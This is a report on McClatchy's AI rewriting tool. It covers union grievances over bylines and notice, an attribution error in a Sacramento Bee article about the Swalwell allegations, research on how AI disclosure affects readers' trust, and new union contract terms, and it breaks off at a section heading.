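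Columbia Journalism Review reported on April 30 that the Bee's reporters were withholding their names. It is unclear whether they still are. Since the September cuts, the 31 signatures no longer reflect who works in the newsroom. Lange said after the layoffs that AI was "clearly part of the plan moving forward", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future*.

The contract right does not depend on how many people signed the letter, but a new reporter who did not sign may have to protest separately unless the paper continues to apply Fusco's assurance to everyone. That reporter may also be less inclined to object, since nearly all of McClatchy's advertisements for reporting jobs in April asked for people who could "leverage AI tools".

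## Miami Herald and Kansas City Star: partial credit and grievances over notice

The Miami Herald kept its reporters' names on articles from the content scaling agent but did not present them as the authors. The line at the top read "produced using AI based on original work by", followed by the name of the reporter whose story the tool had rewritten. In April, the unions at the Herald and the Kansas City Star, like the Bee's, accused McClatchy of introducing the tool without the notice their contracts required.

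### The Herald's credit line

Unlike an ordinary byline, the Herald's line lets readers know that a reporter did the original work and that AI produced the version they are reading. Omitting the name would free the reporter from any association with the AI version, but readers would have to follow the link to the original story to learn who gathered the facts.

The "reporting by" line in the Centre Daily Times gave readers much the same information, but the words "produced with AI assistance" suggested that a person had written the article with some help. "Produced using AI" describes something like the Publix summary more accurately.

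The Herald's credit line doesn't name anyone who checked the AI version, while some of the Bee's named an editor. A Herald reader who spots a mistake will see only one name, and that person may have got the fact right in the original.

McClatchy told its own staff that the tool "doesn't have a byline" because it is "like a word processor or a research database", according to TheWrap. Newspapers don't credit word processors, but the Herald was telling readers that AI had produced the article, which was closer to the company's public promise of a clear notice.

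### What the Herald's contract provides

The Herald's union contract "outlines reporters' control over their bylines", according to TheWrap, which did not quote the clause. Reporters' names were still appearing in April, so the clause may cover bylines but not a credit for original work. It may also cover both, and most reporters may have chosen not to object.

The contract's terms on AI are even less clear. In January, Columbia Journalism Review described "AI protections" in Miami that allowed the company to use AI for transcription, data analysis, summarization and several other purposes. The list matches McClatchy's public policy, which the magazine quoted from the Herald's website. Bryan Clark, the union officer in Idaho, said the policy was "not necessarily terrible" but that the company could "change it anytime they like". An employer cannot change a signed contract at will, so the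 protections were probably company policy rather than part of the contract. They would not have helped the Herald's journalists much anyway, because they permitted summaries.

At least one prominent Herald journalist refused. Julie K. Brown, the investigative reporter who exposed Jeffrey Epstein's systematic abuse of young women, would not let McClatchy put her name on AI summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. The Pulitzer Prizes recognized her this year for the Epstein reporting. The union did not say when she refused or whether she also objected to the "based on original work by" wording, and it had an obvious interest in citing a famous name. A paper has good reason to accommodate a reporter as well known as Brown whatever her contract says, but a less well-known colleague would need the clause.

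The Herald may have changed its practice since April. Mills Rodrigo reported in October that managers in many McClatchy newsrooms had put editors' names on the tool's articles instead of reporters'. The report linked to a Herald crime story as an example of the AI disclosures on these articles.

### Five grievances

The unions at the Herald, the Bee and the Star filed their grievances in the same week in April. Some of them had already asked the company for details about the tool, complaining of "limited information and mixed messaging", TheWrap reported. By April 30, the union at the Idaho Statesman and the Washington State News Guild had also filed, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Washington guild represents four papers, so the five grievances covered eight, about half of McClatchy's unionized papers.

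According to published accounts, the allegation in every case is that McClatchy broke a clause requiring advance notice, normally 30 days, before a major technological change. The circumstances differed, and some of the differences could affect the result.

- **Miami Herald:** The Herald was among the first papers to use the tool. That could make the lack of notice look worse, but if the Herald's contract has a filing deadline like Charlotte's 28 days, McClatchy could argue that the grievance came too late.
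- **Sacramento Bee:** The newsroom found out because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story, Mills Rodrigo reported. Ariane Lange called the rollout "incredibly ham-fisted".
- **Kansas City Star:** The published accounts report the grievance but do not explain how the Star's journalists learned of the tool or how the paper credited its articles.
- **Idaho Statesman:** The paper was not yet using the tool when TheWrap first reported the Bee's protest in early April. McClatchy introduced it there later that month, when it already knew that the Bee's union was objecting to the lack of notice.
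- **Washington State:** The four papers' last contract had expired almost a year before their journalists held a one-day strike in May, according to West (2026), in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*. McClatchy could therefore dispute whether an arbitrator had the power to hear a grievance about a tool it introduced after the contract expired.

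None of these accounts includes the remedy the unions wanted. Notice alone would be nearly useless by the time of a hearing, because the journalists would have known about the tool for months. A union would gain more from an order suspending the tool until the company had given proper notice and answered the union's questions.

### Is the tool a major technological change?

McClatchy has not argued its side of the grievances in public. Its best argument would probably be that the content scaling agent merely improved on AI products it already had. The company's public policy of spring 2025 already listed summaries of reporters' stories among its uses of AI. In June 2025 the Bee ran an AI summary of housing projects in Sacramento, and papers in Idaho and Washington were publishing AI "curations" well before the new tool arrived. McClatchy could also argue that waiting 30 days before each improvement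 would make ordinary software updates very slow.

The company could add that the tool does not change the facts, that a person reviews every draft, and that reporters in Charlotte do not have to use it. The comparison with a word processor would help the company less than it seems to, because the switch from typewriters to computers was itself among the most major changes in newspaper technology. After it, newspapers no longer needed typesetters to retype reporters' copy.

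The unions could begin by citing what executives told the staff. At the March meeting, Eric Nelson called the tool "a powerful addition to our toolbox". Clark told TheWrap that in contract talks in the Pacific Northwest, the company had asked for as much flexibility as possible for "this emerging technology". It would be awkward for McClatchy to tell an arbitrator that the same technology was a routine update. But managers often exaggerate when promoting something to their staff, and an arbitrator might care more about how the work had changed.

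The unions have better evidence on that point. The Stranger reported that editors reviewed the older curations, so these added little to reporters' duties. Setty called the duty to check the new tool's rewrites "a new layer of work". The tool also produces video scripts and versions of stories for different audiences, which goes well beyond collecting summaries in a list.

The number of AI articles might help the unions as well. One technical analysis found that as much as 20 percent of the articles on the Herald's and the Star's sites were AI-generated, according to Mills Rodrigo. But McClatchy also publishes AI-powered reports on consumer trends from Trend Hunter, a company it owns, so the figure does not measure the content scaling agent alone.

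The unions seem to have the stronger argument, mainly because the tool gave reporters a new task. The company's history of using AI summaries is a good answer to a complaint about a few bullet points, but a weaker answer to a complaint about the whole tool. An arbitrator could reasonably disagree, since "major" is vague and an extra check on an occasional article may not take long.

### The Politico ruling

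Journalists at Politico had already won a similar case under a more specific contract. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

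The guild filed grievances in August 2024 over two products:

- **Live Summaries** covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Politico placed the AI summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing, and did not correct them despite factual errors and missing context.
- **Capitol AI Report-Builder** let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate 500-word reports that cited journalists' bylined work. Nobody in the newsroom reviewed the reports, some of which contained "glaring errors".

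On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract on both products by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". These details come from the union, and Press Gazette also attributed the findings to the union.

After several more months of negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This gave the guild much more than the 60 days' notice it had not received.

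The McClatchy unions would find it harder to get the same result. Politico's contract named AI and required bargaining, while the McClatchy clauses, as the press has described them, require only notice of a major technological change. People also review McClatchy's AI articles before publication, so an arbitrator could not fault the company for publishing AI work unedited, as Politico did. The NewsGuild called the ruling an important precedent, but an arbitrator in a McClatchy case would have to apply McClatchy's contract and could use the Politico decision only as an example.

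The closest parallel is the Report-Builder, which also made new texts out of journalists' published work. Under Politico's wording, the McClatchy unions would have to prove only that the tool materially affected their members' jobs, not that it was "major". The new duty to check AI articles would be good evidence of such an effect.

### The Charlotte Observer's arrangement

The Charlotte Observer's union got a concession within weeks, apparently without filing a grievance. An editor demonstrated the tool to the staff on March 18. About two weeks later, union members met with newsroom leaders about their concerns, and the two sides established that reporters did not have to use the tool, a person familiar with the matter told TheWrap.

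The union may have had good reason to settle the matter through talks. Its contract was set to expire on December 13, 2025, three months before the demonstration. Unless the two sides had extended it, a formal grievance might have met the same objection as the one in Washington State.

Unlike a notice clause, the arrangement lets reporters decline to use the tool after the company has introduced it. But as TheWrap described it, the arrangement covers only reporters' own use. An editor could presumably still put a reporter's story through the tool, and TheWrap did not report any agreement about whose name would then appear or who would have to check the result. It is also unclear whether the arrangement is in writing. If it is not, a new editor or an order from headquarters could end it.

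### No public outcome

As of early December 2026, none of the five grievances appears to have a publicly reported outcome. Columbia Journalism Review mentioned the Herald grievance on September 17, after layoffs had cut about a quarter of that newsroom. Mills Rodrigo mentioned the grievances at the Bee, the Statesman and the Washington papers on October 8. Neither reported a ruling, settlement or withdrawal. In Idaho and Washington, a new contract ratified in July may have made the old notice clause less important to both sides.

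The unions may still be pursuing their cases despite the silence. Under a timetable like Charlotte's, a union that filed in April could have waited until late July or early August to demand an arbitrator. The Politico case took 15 months from grievance to ruling, and at that pace the McClatchy unions would get a ruling in about July 2027.

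## The Swalwell article: an error in an AI rewrite

The grievances are about how McClatchy introduced the content scaling agent, so an arbitrator could decide them without considering whether the agent's articles are accurate. The best-documented mistake in one of those articles appeared in the Sacramento Bee in April 2026, in a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman who had been running for governor of California.

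On April 10, the San Francisco Chronicle and CNN published accounts from four women. A former Swalwell staffer said he had sexually assaulted her twice, and the other three described unwanted advances or explicit messages. Swalwell denied wrongdoing. He left the race within days and announced on April 13 that he would resign from Congress, vowing to fight what he called "serious, false allegations", according to Bloomberg's *Democrat Swalwell to Quit Congress After Sexual Assault Claims* (2026).

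The Bee used the tool to turn its own coverage into another article. One sentence in the new article "conflated the experiences of different women", Setty reported. The reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction.

Setty did not quote the sentence, so it is hard to judge how serious the mistake was. But correct attribution mattered. *Allies pressure Swalwell to quit California governor's race over sexual assault allegations*, by Paviour, Russell and Melhado for the Bee, reported that Swalwell's attorney had sent letters demanding that two of the women recant or face legal action. A sentence that attributed one woman's experience to another could have made the second woman's own account look inconsistent.

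### An error or an unclear sentence?

Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, gave Setty a different account. He said that the Bee's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and that an editor then changed it because it was "unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a certain statement was attributed to".

Both accounts of the error could describe the same sentence. For example, a paragraph might summarize what one woman said, and the next sentence might begin "She also said" but report something a different woman had said. An editor might call that unclear, but most readers would wrongly believe that the first woman had said both things.

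Farmer's appeal to the review is weak because, by Setty's account, the reviewers had missed the mistake. His phrase "four anonymous witnesses" also doesn't match the story by Paviour and colleagues, which named one of the four women. The tool may have worked from a different story, or Farmer may have been speaking loosely. The deletion fits Setty's account slightly better, since a few extra words would normally fix an unclear attribution, but it is weak evidence because deleting a doubtful line is also the quickest way for an editor to deal with it.

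Whether it was an error affects whether the Bee owed its readers a correction. Under McClatchy's 2020 ethical guidelines, newsrooms that update a digital story "because of an error" must say so and give the date or time. In its AI policy, McClatchy extends this to errors "whether made by humans or AI" and promises to handle corrections to AI stories like any others. The copy of the AI policy on the Miami Herald's site is dated April 1, 2026, the same month as the Swalwell article.

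If the women's experiences were mixed up, the Bee broke this policy. If the sentence was only unclear, the guidelines do not plainly require a note, although they also tell journalists to be "forthright and honest" with readers. In either case, the Bee could easily have noted, without repeating any allegation, that an earlier version had confused statements by two of the women or had not made clear who said what.

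The New York Times was more open about a similar mistake that spring. Its story about Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had included a quotation from the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually a summary of his views, which an AI tool had presented as a quotation. The Times explained this to readers and said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

The Bee's silence may not have been unusual at McClatchy. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Idaho Statesman's union, said the company had also deleted the 2025 item that wrongly announced a brewery's closure, again without a correction, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'* (2026). Lycklama was on strike when he said this, and there is no company account to compare with his. The brewery's experience shows why deleting a mistake is not enough.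 Months after the item ran, people were still calling at least once a week to ask whether the brewery was open, The Stranger reported.

The promise to correct AI errors is also difficult for employees to enforce. During contract talks in the Pacific Northwest, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting AI-created work, Columbia Journalism Review reported in January. If the contract included such a policy, a union could file a grievance over a missing correction. As it is, the company mostly decides whether it has kept its promise.

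### How one source can produce a false sentence

Confining the tool to the stories a user gives it does little to stop it from confusing the people in them.

Software can produce a false summary without adding any outside information. For example, a report on a council meeting might include one resident who says her basement flooded and another who says the city ignored his calls. A summary might then read, "A resident said her basement flooded and the city ignored her calls." Both complaints are in the report, but they came from different residents.

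Shortening a story makes this error more likely because the details that distinguish people, such as jobs, dates and the name of the newspaper that interviewed each person, can look dispensable in bullet points and are often cut first. The language model writes new sentences instead of copying old ones, so it has to match each statement to the right person again. Djordje Padejski, the journalism professor, told CapRadio that such models optimize for probability and coherence and "don't optimize for truth". The error in the council sentence is easy to miss because the sentence is coherent.

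The story by Paviour and colleagues would have been hard to shorten, whether or not it was the one the Bee gave the tool. Two of the women described drinking with Swalwell and later being in a hotel room, and three described explicit pictures or messages. The former staff member's account starts near the top, breaks off for a long passage about endorsements and the governor's race, and resumes at the end. The reporters call her "the unnamed woman" there, although three of the four women are unnamed. A careful reader can tell which woman they mean because the passage mentions that she worked for Swalwell. A summary that left out that detail could easily attribute her account to someone else.

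The same features could explain why the reporters missed the mistake. Someone who knows a story well will recognize every part of a merged sentence as true. To catch the error, they would have to check who made each statement, which takes much longer than reading for anything unfamiliar. Setty suggested another possible reason, that the tool had added to the reporters' work. Both may have played a part, but neither Setty nor Farmer said how long the review took or how the reporters did it.

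### The assurance about facts

McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". If Setty's account is right, the Swalwell article disproves this, because the tool changed which woman had which experience. Readers would be misled about who said what, even though every experience came from the original story. McClatchy could therefore claim only in a narrow sense that the tool invented nothing.

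Setty reported that the Bee's evening roundups, which the tool also produced, mixed up days of the week. These mistakes are much smaller, but they still change facts, so they count against the assurance regardless of the disputed sentence. They may come from combining stories that each named days relative to their own publication dates, though Setty did not give a cause.

The company's claim would have been easier to defend if it had said that it designed the tool to avoid changing facts. It evidently knows that mistakes are possible, because it requires a person to review every draft. Telling those reviewers that the tool does not change facts gives them a reason to check less carefully.

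In McClatchy's policy, the public assurance about AI that can "hallucinate" follows a description of stories built from templates. AI summaries appear under their own heading, with a promise that editors review them. McClatchy could therefore say that it never meant the assurance to cover summaries. But the assurance refers to "our automated content", and a reader who had just finished an AI summary would reasonably think it applied.

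Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, went further than either assurance by calling the tool "more accurate" than rewriting stories by hand. She may be right, since people make mistakes in summaries too. But TheWrap reported no figures from her to support the claim, and the Swalwell case is only one known error, which is too little evidence to judge how often the tool makes mistakes.

### Other errors and the work of checking

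Ariane Lange, of the Bee's union, said reporters had found errors while editing AI versions of their own stories. These errors are a better guide to the tool's accuracy than the errors that were published, because they come from its output before anyone has corrected it. Neither Lange nor the company has said how many there were.

Accounts from elsewhere in the chain are similar and give just as little detail. The NewsGuild, which was helping journalists at the Centre Daily Times to organize, said reporters and editors there were losing time to errors "introduced by the model", but gave no examples. Straight Arrow reported the same complaint from some McClatchy reporters who had refused to use the tool. The best-known rewrite from the Centre Daily Times, about the closed military museum, got its central fact right.

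The unions have more specific examples from McClatchy's other AI products. Union members in the Pacific Northwest reviewed dozens of "curations", the older lists of AI summaries, and found errors in many of them, The Stranger reported. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston, a mistake much like the Swalwell article's confusion of the women. Other lists credited the Tri-City Herald with community guides that local organizations had written to promote themselves. In July the union also complained that AI content had included sales at Washington businesses that had already closed, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). The union said no reporter had contributed to that content or reviewed it.

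Those examples show what can happen when reporters do not check AI articles, but the reporters reviewed the Swalwell article and it still contained an error. Review probably catches most mistakes, as McClatchy could reasonably argue. But the tool saves the least time on the stories where a mistake could do the most harm, because the time a check takes depends more on the content of the AI version than on its length. A reporter can check four bullet points about supermarket scales in a few minutes, while checking four about four accusers may require going back to notes and recordings, or to other outlets' reports.

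The review also affects who takes the blame. The Bee had promised not to put reporters' names on the tool's articles, but Farmer defended the Swalwell piece on the grounds that "our journalists" had approved it. Withholding a byline protects a reporter's name in public, but the company can still hold the reporter responsible for the software's errors. The contract that McClatchy's Washington papers ratified in July bars the company from disciplining union members for a chatbot's mistakes.

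### What studies of AI summaries measure

Neither McClatchy nor its unions have published an error rate for the tool, and research on other AI products is only a rough guide. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, released a study in which professional journalists judged the "news integrity" of more than 3,000 AI responses and found at least one significant problem in almost half. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* cites the study in a discussion of newsrooms that use AI.

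That figure almost certainly overstates the problem in McClatchy's published articles. The study tested AI assistants that answer questions about the news and find their own sources, so they can use an outdated article or credit the wrong outlet. At the Bee, an editor chooses the source for the tool. The study also judged the answers before any editor could correct them, and "news integrity" covers more than factual accuracy. AI models have also improved since then. Still, both the assistants and McClatchy's tool have to restate what reporters wrote without changing its meaning.

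Bloomberg's AI summaries are a closer match because they condense the company's own articles. Bloomberg announced them in January 2025, and within months several had contained errors, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. CNN still described AI errors in news as rare. It did not compare the number of errors with the number of summaries, so its report can't be used to estimate how often the summaries were wrong.

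Politico's Report-Builder made factual errors even though it drew on Politico's own archive, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. But it had more chances to make them than a tool that rewrites one story for an editor, because it worked from a whole archive.

Even a good error rate can mislead if it counts facts instead of articles. Padejski told CapRadio that computer scientists celebrate accuracy above 80 percent, while journalism "does not tolerate" it. If a tool gets 99 percent of individual facts right, each summary contains ten facts, and the errors are independent, roughly one summary in ten will contain a mistake (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.90). If reviewers then catch nine of every ten faulty summaries, about one published summary in a hundred will still be wrong. These numbers are invented, but McClatchy could find the real ones fairly easily by taking a few hundred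 of the tool's drafts and a similar number of rewrites by people, hiding which were which, and having journalists check every statement against the original stories.

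## What a reporter's name does for readers and for Google

The reporters feared that putting their names on AI-made articles would mislead readers and damage their own credibility, while Eric Nelson wanted the names to show "authority" to Google. Nelson also called it "very important to say that this is from our reported stories", TheWrap reported. Researchers have tested parts of the reporters' claim, and Google has published a lot that is relevant to Nelson's.

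### What an AI label does to trust

Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that readers rate both an article and its source as slightly less credible when the label credits AI. The effect was statistically significant, and it was larger when a person had actually written the text. Software writes the first draft of McClatchy's versions, so the effect there may be at the lower end.

A reporter's name has such a small effect on readers that a large experiment detected little of it. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, showed 820 people news attributed to either a human or an AI author. Some first received instructions that drew their attention to the author, in case earlier studies had found no effect because people had overlooked the byline. Nine of the eleven outcomes showed no significant difference. On the other two,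 readers rated the news attributed to a human as more authentic and more trustworthy.

Two results out of eleven are weak evidence. If the author made no difference and the outcomes were independent, two or more would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold about one time in ten. But both results point in the same direction as the 31 combined studies.

Readers sound more worried when researchers ask them about labels directly. In 2024 Trusting News, a journalism training organization, collected more than 6,000 survey responses through ten news organizations. The Journalist's Resource reported that 94 percent of respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, and 92 percent wanted to know that a person had checked the result. Newsrooms then put disclosures on real stories, and most of the disclosures included a note that a journalist had reviewed the content, according to Trusting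 News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing* reports that 42 percent of respondents still said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story.

That figure probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary readers. The survey asked people whether the label had changed their trust, which invites them to treat the label as a reason for doubt. People who answer questions about AI also probably care about it more than most.

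The length of the label may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) compared detailed disclosures, one-line disclosures and no disclosure. Detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscription rates, while one-line disclosures did about as well as none. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect from one-line disclosures. Still, it gives McClatchy little reason to drop a short credit like the Miami Herald's.

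### What a person's name adds

Most of this research cannot isolate the effect of a reporter's name, because replacing a human author with an AI one discloses AI and removes the person at the same time. Separating the two effects would require comparing versions of the same AI article that all disclose AI but only some of which name a reporter.

An experiment described in the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* came closer, because it tested bylines that credited both a writer and AI. The researchers gave 269 adults (PsyPost's figure) the same article about the safety of the sweetener aspartame, with one of five bylines. One credited a "staff writer", one credited artificial intelligence, and the other three credited a staff writer with an AI "tool", AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration".

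Mentioning AI lowered the credibility of the source and the author. But most participants thought that people had contributed the most, whichever byline they saw. Some guessed that the AI had helped with research, and others that it had written a first draft. The more of the work participants attributed to AI, the less credible they found the article.

This supports the reporters' claim that their names could mislead. If readers already assume that a person did most of the work, a reporter's name beside "produced with AI assistance" will probably strengthen that assumption, even though the tool wrote the draft.

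The study also gives the company a reason to want names. Readers suspected AI even behind the "staff writer" byline because it named nobody, so a credit to "The Sacramento Bee staff" might look more automated than the editors intended. But if readers take a name as a sign of human work, putting names on articles that software drafted will make that sign less reliable, including on the stories reporters wrote themselves.

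None of the five bylines used a real person's name. No published experiment appears to have tested a line like the Herald's, which names a reporter for the original work and credits AI with the new version. These studies also don't track one reporter's reputation over time. A better test would show readers an AI summary with the reporter's name, an editor's name or neither, tell some of them about an error in it, and then ask how much they would trust the reporter's next story.

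The closest evidence on reputation comes from experiments in which people learned afterwards that AI had been used. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), with 997 participants, found that bylines crediting AI alone or a person working with AI made no significant difference to credibility, readability or usefulness. When the researchers concealed the AI and revealed it later, the credibility of both the article and its source fell. The results are preliminary, but *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found similar damage to the source among 1,500 people who read public health messages. People in that experiment who were told at the start also found the message less credible, and they retained 17 percent less of the information.

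These findings apply less to the Herald and the Centre Daily Times, where readers learned about the AI from the credit line, than to the articles in Wichita and Raleigh that, by Kathy Vetter's account, carried ordinary bylines and did not need to mention AI. They also apply to the explainers written for Google if a reporter forgets to add the disclaimer. A reader who later discovers how the paper made one of these articles can blame the reporter named on it. The reporters' fear for their credibility is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a particular reporter would lose.

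### What Google recommends and what it ranks

In its guidance on AI content, Google (2023) suggests that publishers use "accurate author bylines" wherever readers might wonder who wrote something, and an AI disclosure wherever they might wonder how it was made. Google also says that giving AI an author byline is "probably not the best way" to inform readers. Vetter, who did not want to "give the AI credit", could cite that point. But Google recommends explaining the AI's part in some other way, and Search Engine Land reproduces Google's suggestion that publishers consider saying why they found automation useful.

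Google News has firmer rules. Google says news sources "should provide" clear bylines and information about their authors. It may remove an article from its news pages for breaking its policies, though the article can still appear elsewhere in search. In explaining these rules, Google (2021) said it allows for different editorial traditions, so a lack of bylines should not affect the credibility of "an otherwise authoritative source".

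Google's public statements give Nelson much less support on ranking. In January 2024 its search liaison, who answers publishers' questions, wrote that bylines "don't help you rank better" and denied that Google checks writers' credentials, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

Nelson probably used "authority" to mean part of what Google calls E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. According to Google's documentation, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Clarify E-E-A-T & Quality Rater Guidelines Documentation*, E-E-A-T is not "a specific ranking factor", but Google's systems use a mix of other factors to find content with these qualities. A reporter's name could conceivably help an article through one of those factors.

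Google also has good reason to keep its ranking details secret, since publishers would exploit them, so its denials may not settle the matter. There is little outside evidence. The Fast Company columnist, whose own publication runs articles under both human and AI bylines, wrote that the human ones rank higher in Google, but called this experience limited. Those articles might rank higher because they are better. The comparison also doesn't test whether a reporter's name helps an article's ranking more than an editor's, which was the choice McClatchy faced.

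A byline would not protect pages that Google considers worthless. Google warns that using generative AI to produce many pages "without adding value for users" may violate its policy on "scaled content abuse". The policy covers pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software wrote them. McClatchy has some reason for concern, because Nelson called for "more inventory" and the explainers are built around search phrases. But an explainer can help a reader who finds it through Google, and Google sets no limit on the number of pages.

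### The company's own advice on names

People working on the content scaling agent had considered this risk. McClatchy's *Scaled Content Policy* (2026), which covers the tool and the company's national content, is a working document on a public website, not an official company statement. It was last updated on April 27, about six weeks after the March staff meeting.

The document argues that Google's policy does not target McClatchy's AI articles, because people review them and named authors with credentials sign them. It then lists practices that would put the company at risk, including publishing an AI version with no byline and putting AI articles under the bylines of "authors who cannot verify they wrote / approved them".

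The second warning matches much of the reporters' objection to Vetter's rule on names. A reporter who corrects mistakes in the AI version of a story because company policy requires it has not necessarily agreed to sign the result, though McClatchy could argue that checking the story amounts to approving it.

McClatchy's *General Guidelines*, on the same website, suggest a way to give an article a named byline without using the reporter's name. They require a named person's byline and forbid staff bylines, on the grounds that Google News might otherwise exclude an article from some of its most prominent places. On an AI-assisted article, the byline goes to whoever "built and first-edited the draft", so an editor at the Sacramento Bee who ran a reporter's story through the tool would get the byline.

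These guidelines weaken Nelson's argument more than Google's own statements do, because they show that even people at McClatchy who believed Google wanted a name did not think it had to be the original reporter's. It is unclear whether local newsrooms had to follow the guidelines, however, and many of the examples in them are celebrity headlines.

The *Scaled Content Policy* also suggests asking whether any reader would be worse off if a page did not exist. The Herald's Publix summary would have trouble passing that test, with or without Howard Cohen's name on it, because the full story was already on the same site. The best argument for it is that some readers want only the four bullet points.

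### When "reporting by" is true

The argument over honesty does not depend on Google. A "reporting by" credit names the person who gathered the facts, and it can be accurate even if that person wrote none of the sentences. Reporters often gather facts for a colleague to write up, and editors reword stories that carry someone else's byline. The Fast Company columnist argued that a byline means "I stand by all these words" and has never meant "I wrote all these words."

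A "Reporting by" credit covers only the facts in the article where it appears, not the wording. Suppose a reporter writes that a school board will vote on whether to close two schools, and the AI version says the board will close them. The credit is then false, because the reporter never reported that.

A "reporting by" credit makes no claim about who wrote the text, but the reporter's approval still matters. To know that the credit is true, the paper needs someone to compare the AI-written version with the original reporting. The reporter is usually the best person for this, since they may have notes, left out of the published story, that would settle a doubtful point. If the reporter hasn't seen the new version, the paper is guessing that the software preserved the facts.

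The Herald's phrase, "based on original work by", is safer because it remains true even if the AI version contains a mistake. It describes where the article came from, not whether its contents are accurate. Readers may still think less of the reporter, since the Kansas experiment suggests that many of them would not work out the difference between the two phrases.

A line can also be accurate but give readers almost no information. The *General Guidelines* prescribe this disclosure for sites that use one of the company's publishing systems: "This article was created by content specialists using various tools, including AI." The sentence would fit whether AI wrote the whole article or only suggested a headline. The guidelines say the company may phase out the requirement.

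A label such as "AI summary of a Bee story, checked by [editor's name]" would tell readers more, and a link to the original story would lead them to the byline of the reporter who wrote it. This would answer Vetter's fair complaint that a label mentioning only AI hides the work behind the facts. It would also respect a reporter's refusal, which accurate credit alone does not do, because a true statement can still use a person's name in a way they have good reason to reject.

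### Rajiv Pant's test for authorship

In June, Rajiv Pant, who led the tool's development, explained his view of authorship in *Where AI assistance ends and the writer begins* (2026). The essay is about his own writing and does not mention McClatchy. Pant asks whose experience is on the page, whose position the piece takes and whose voice it is written in. He considers AI's help to be assistance as long as it doesn't change any of those answers, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask what percentage of a text came from AI.

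He allows a good deal of AI use under this rule. By "voice" he means expression that a writer deliberately adopts and will defend, no matter who drafted it. He sometimes has a model draft his prose, but only after he has worked out what he thinks, and then decides what to keep. He suggests checking whether a piece has a real author by asking the person to defend a paragraph or take the argument further.

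One passage supports the company's position: Pant lists "reformatting a piece to a different length for a different venue" among the mechanical tasks that don't threaten anyone's authorship. Vetter described the tool in almost the same way. But Pant is discussing his own drafts, which he writes, gives to the model and approves himself.

The answers change when an editor puts a reporter's story through the tool. The reporter still did the reporting. A news story may not take a position, but it has an angle, which the editor or the software may have changed. The voice is the reporter's only if the reporter has gone through the draft and adopted it. By Pant's test, a reporter who took no part in the new version should not have an ordinary byline on it. The editor did none of the reporting and so has a weak claim too, which is a good argument for a credit line that lists the reporting and the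 new version separately.

The reporters in Wichita and Raleigh might pass the test if they reworked their drafts as thoroughly as Vetter said. Whether they should have mentioned the AI is a separate question. Pant acknowledges that readers may trust his essay less because he admits using a model to draft it, but says he would still rather admit it. He also considers writing without AI tools as legitimate as his own approach, a more tolerant view than Nelson's warning to "defiant" journalists.

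## Centre Daily Times, Idaho and Washington: new contract terms on AI

The journalists at the Centre Daily Times, which covers State College, Pennsylvania, had no contract that let them keep their names off articles from the content scaling agent (CSA), so they formed a union to get one. The five McClatchy papers in Idaho and Washington State already had unions, which had been negotiating with the company since May 2025 and had made AI a main subject of the talks. All six papers had new contracts by the end of August 2026.

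### A union in State College

The Centre Daily Times was one of the papers where McClatchy first tested the tool. Its AI articles initially carried a generic AI staff byline, but in February the company began putting reporters' names on them, according to the NewsGuild. Many of their colleagues had not yet heard of the company's rule on names, which Kathy Vetter explained to staff only in March.

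In late April a handful of the journalists began to discuss a union after reading that reporters elsewhere in the chain were refusing to put their names on AI-written articles. Within two weeks all seven had signed union cards. In May they asked McClatchy to recognize the union voluntarily, without an election, and the company agreed to let an independent party check the cards against its staff lists. The NewsGuild counted six McClatchy newsrooms that had unionized in six years, all with the company's voluntary recognition.

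The Centre Daily Times union gained recognition in June, began bargaining in July, and in August ratified a contract covering eight workers, according to the NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*. The Idaho Statesman's journalists had needed two years to get their first contract, according to the NewsGuild's *Idaho NewsGuild members vote unanimously to ratify first union contract*.

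Jon Sauber, a sports reporter in State College, said that without the Philadelphia guild and colleagues at other McClatchy papers, "we likely wouldn't even be halfway finished right now". McClatchy had already accepted AI terms in Idaho and Washington by the time the Pennsylvania talks began, and Sacramento's reporters already had a byline right. The new union was probably asking mostly for terms the company had already granted elsewhere. Josh Moyer, one of the organizers, thanked McClatchy for bargaining in good faith. The guilds in Idaho and Washington had accused the company of failing to do so.

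### Withholding a byline "without penalty"

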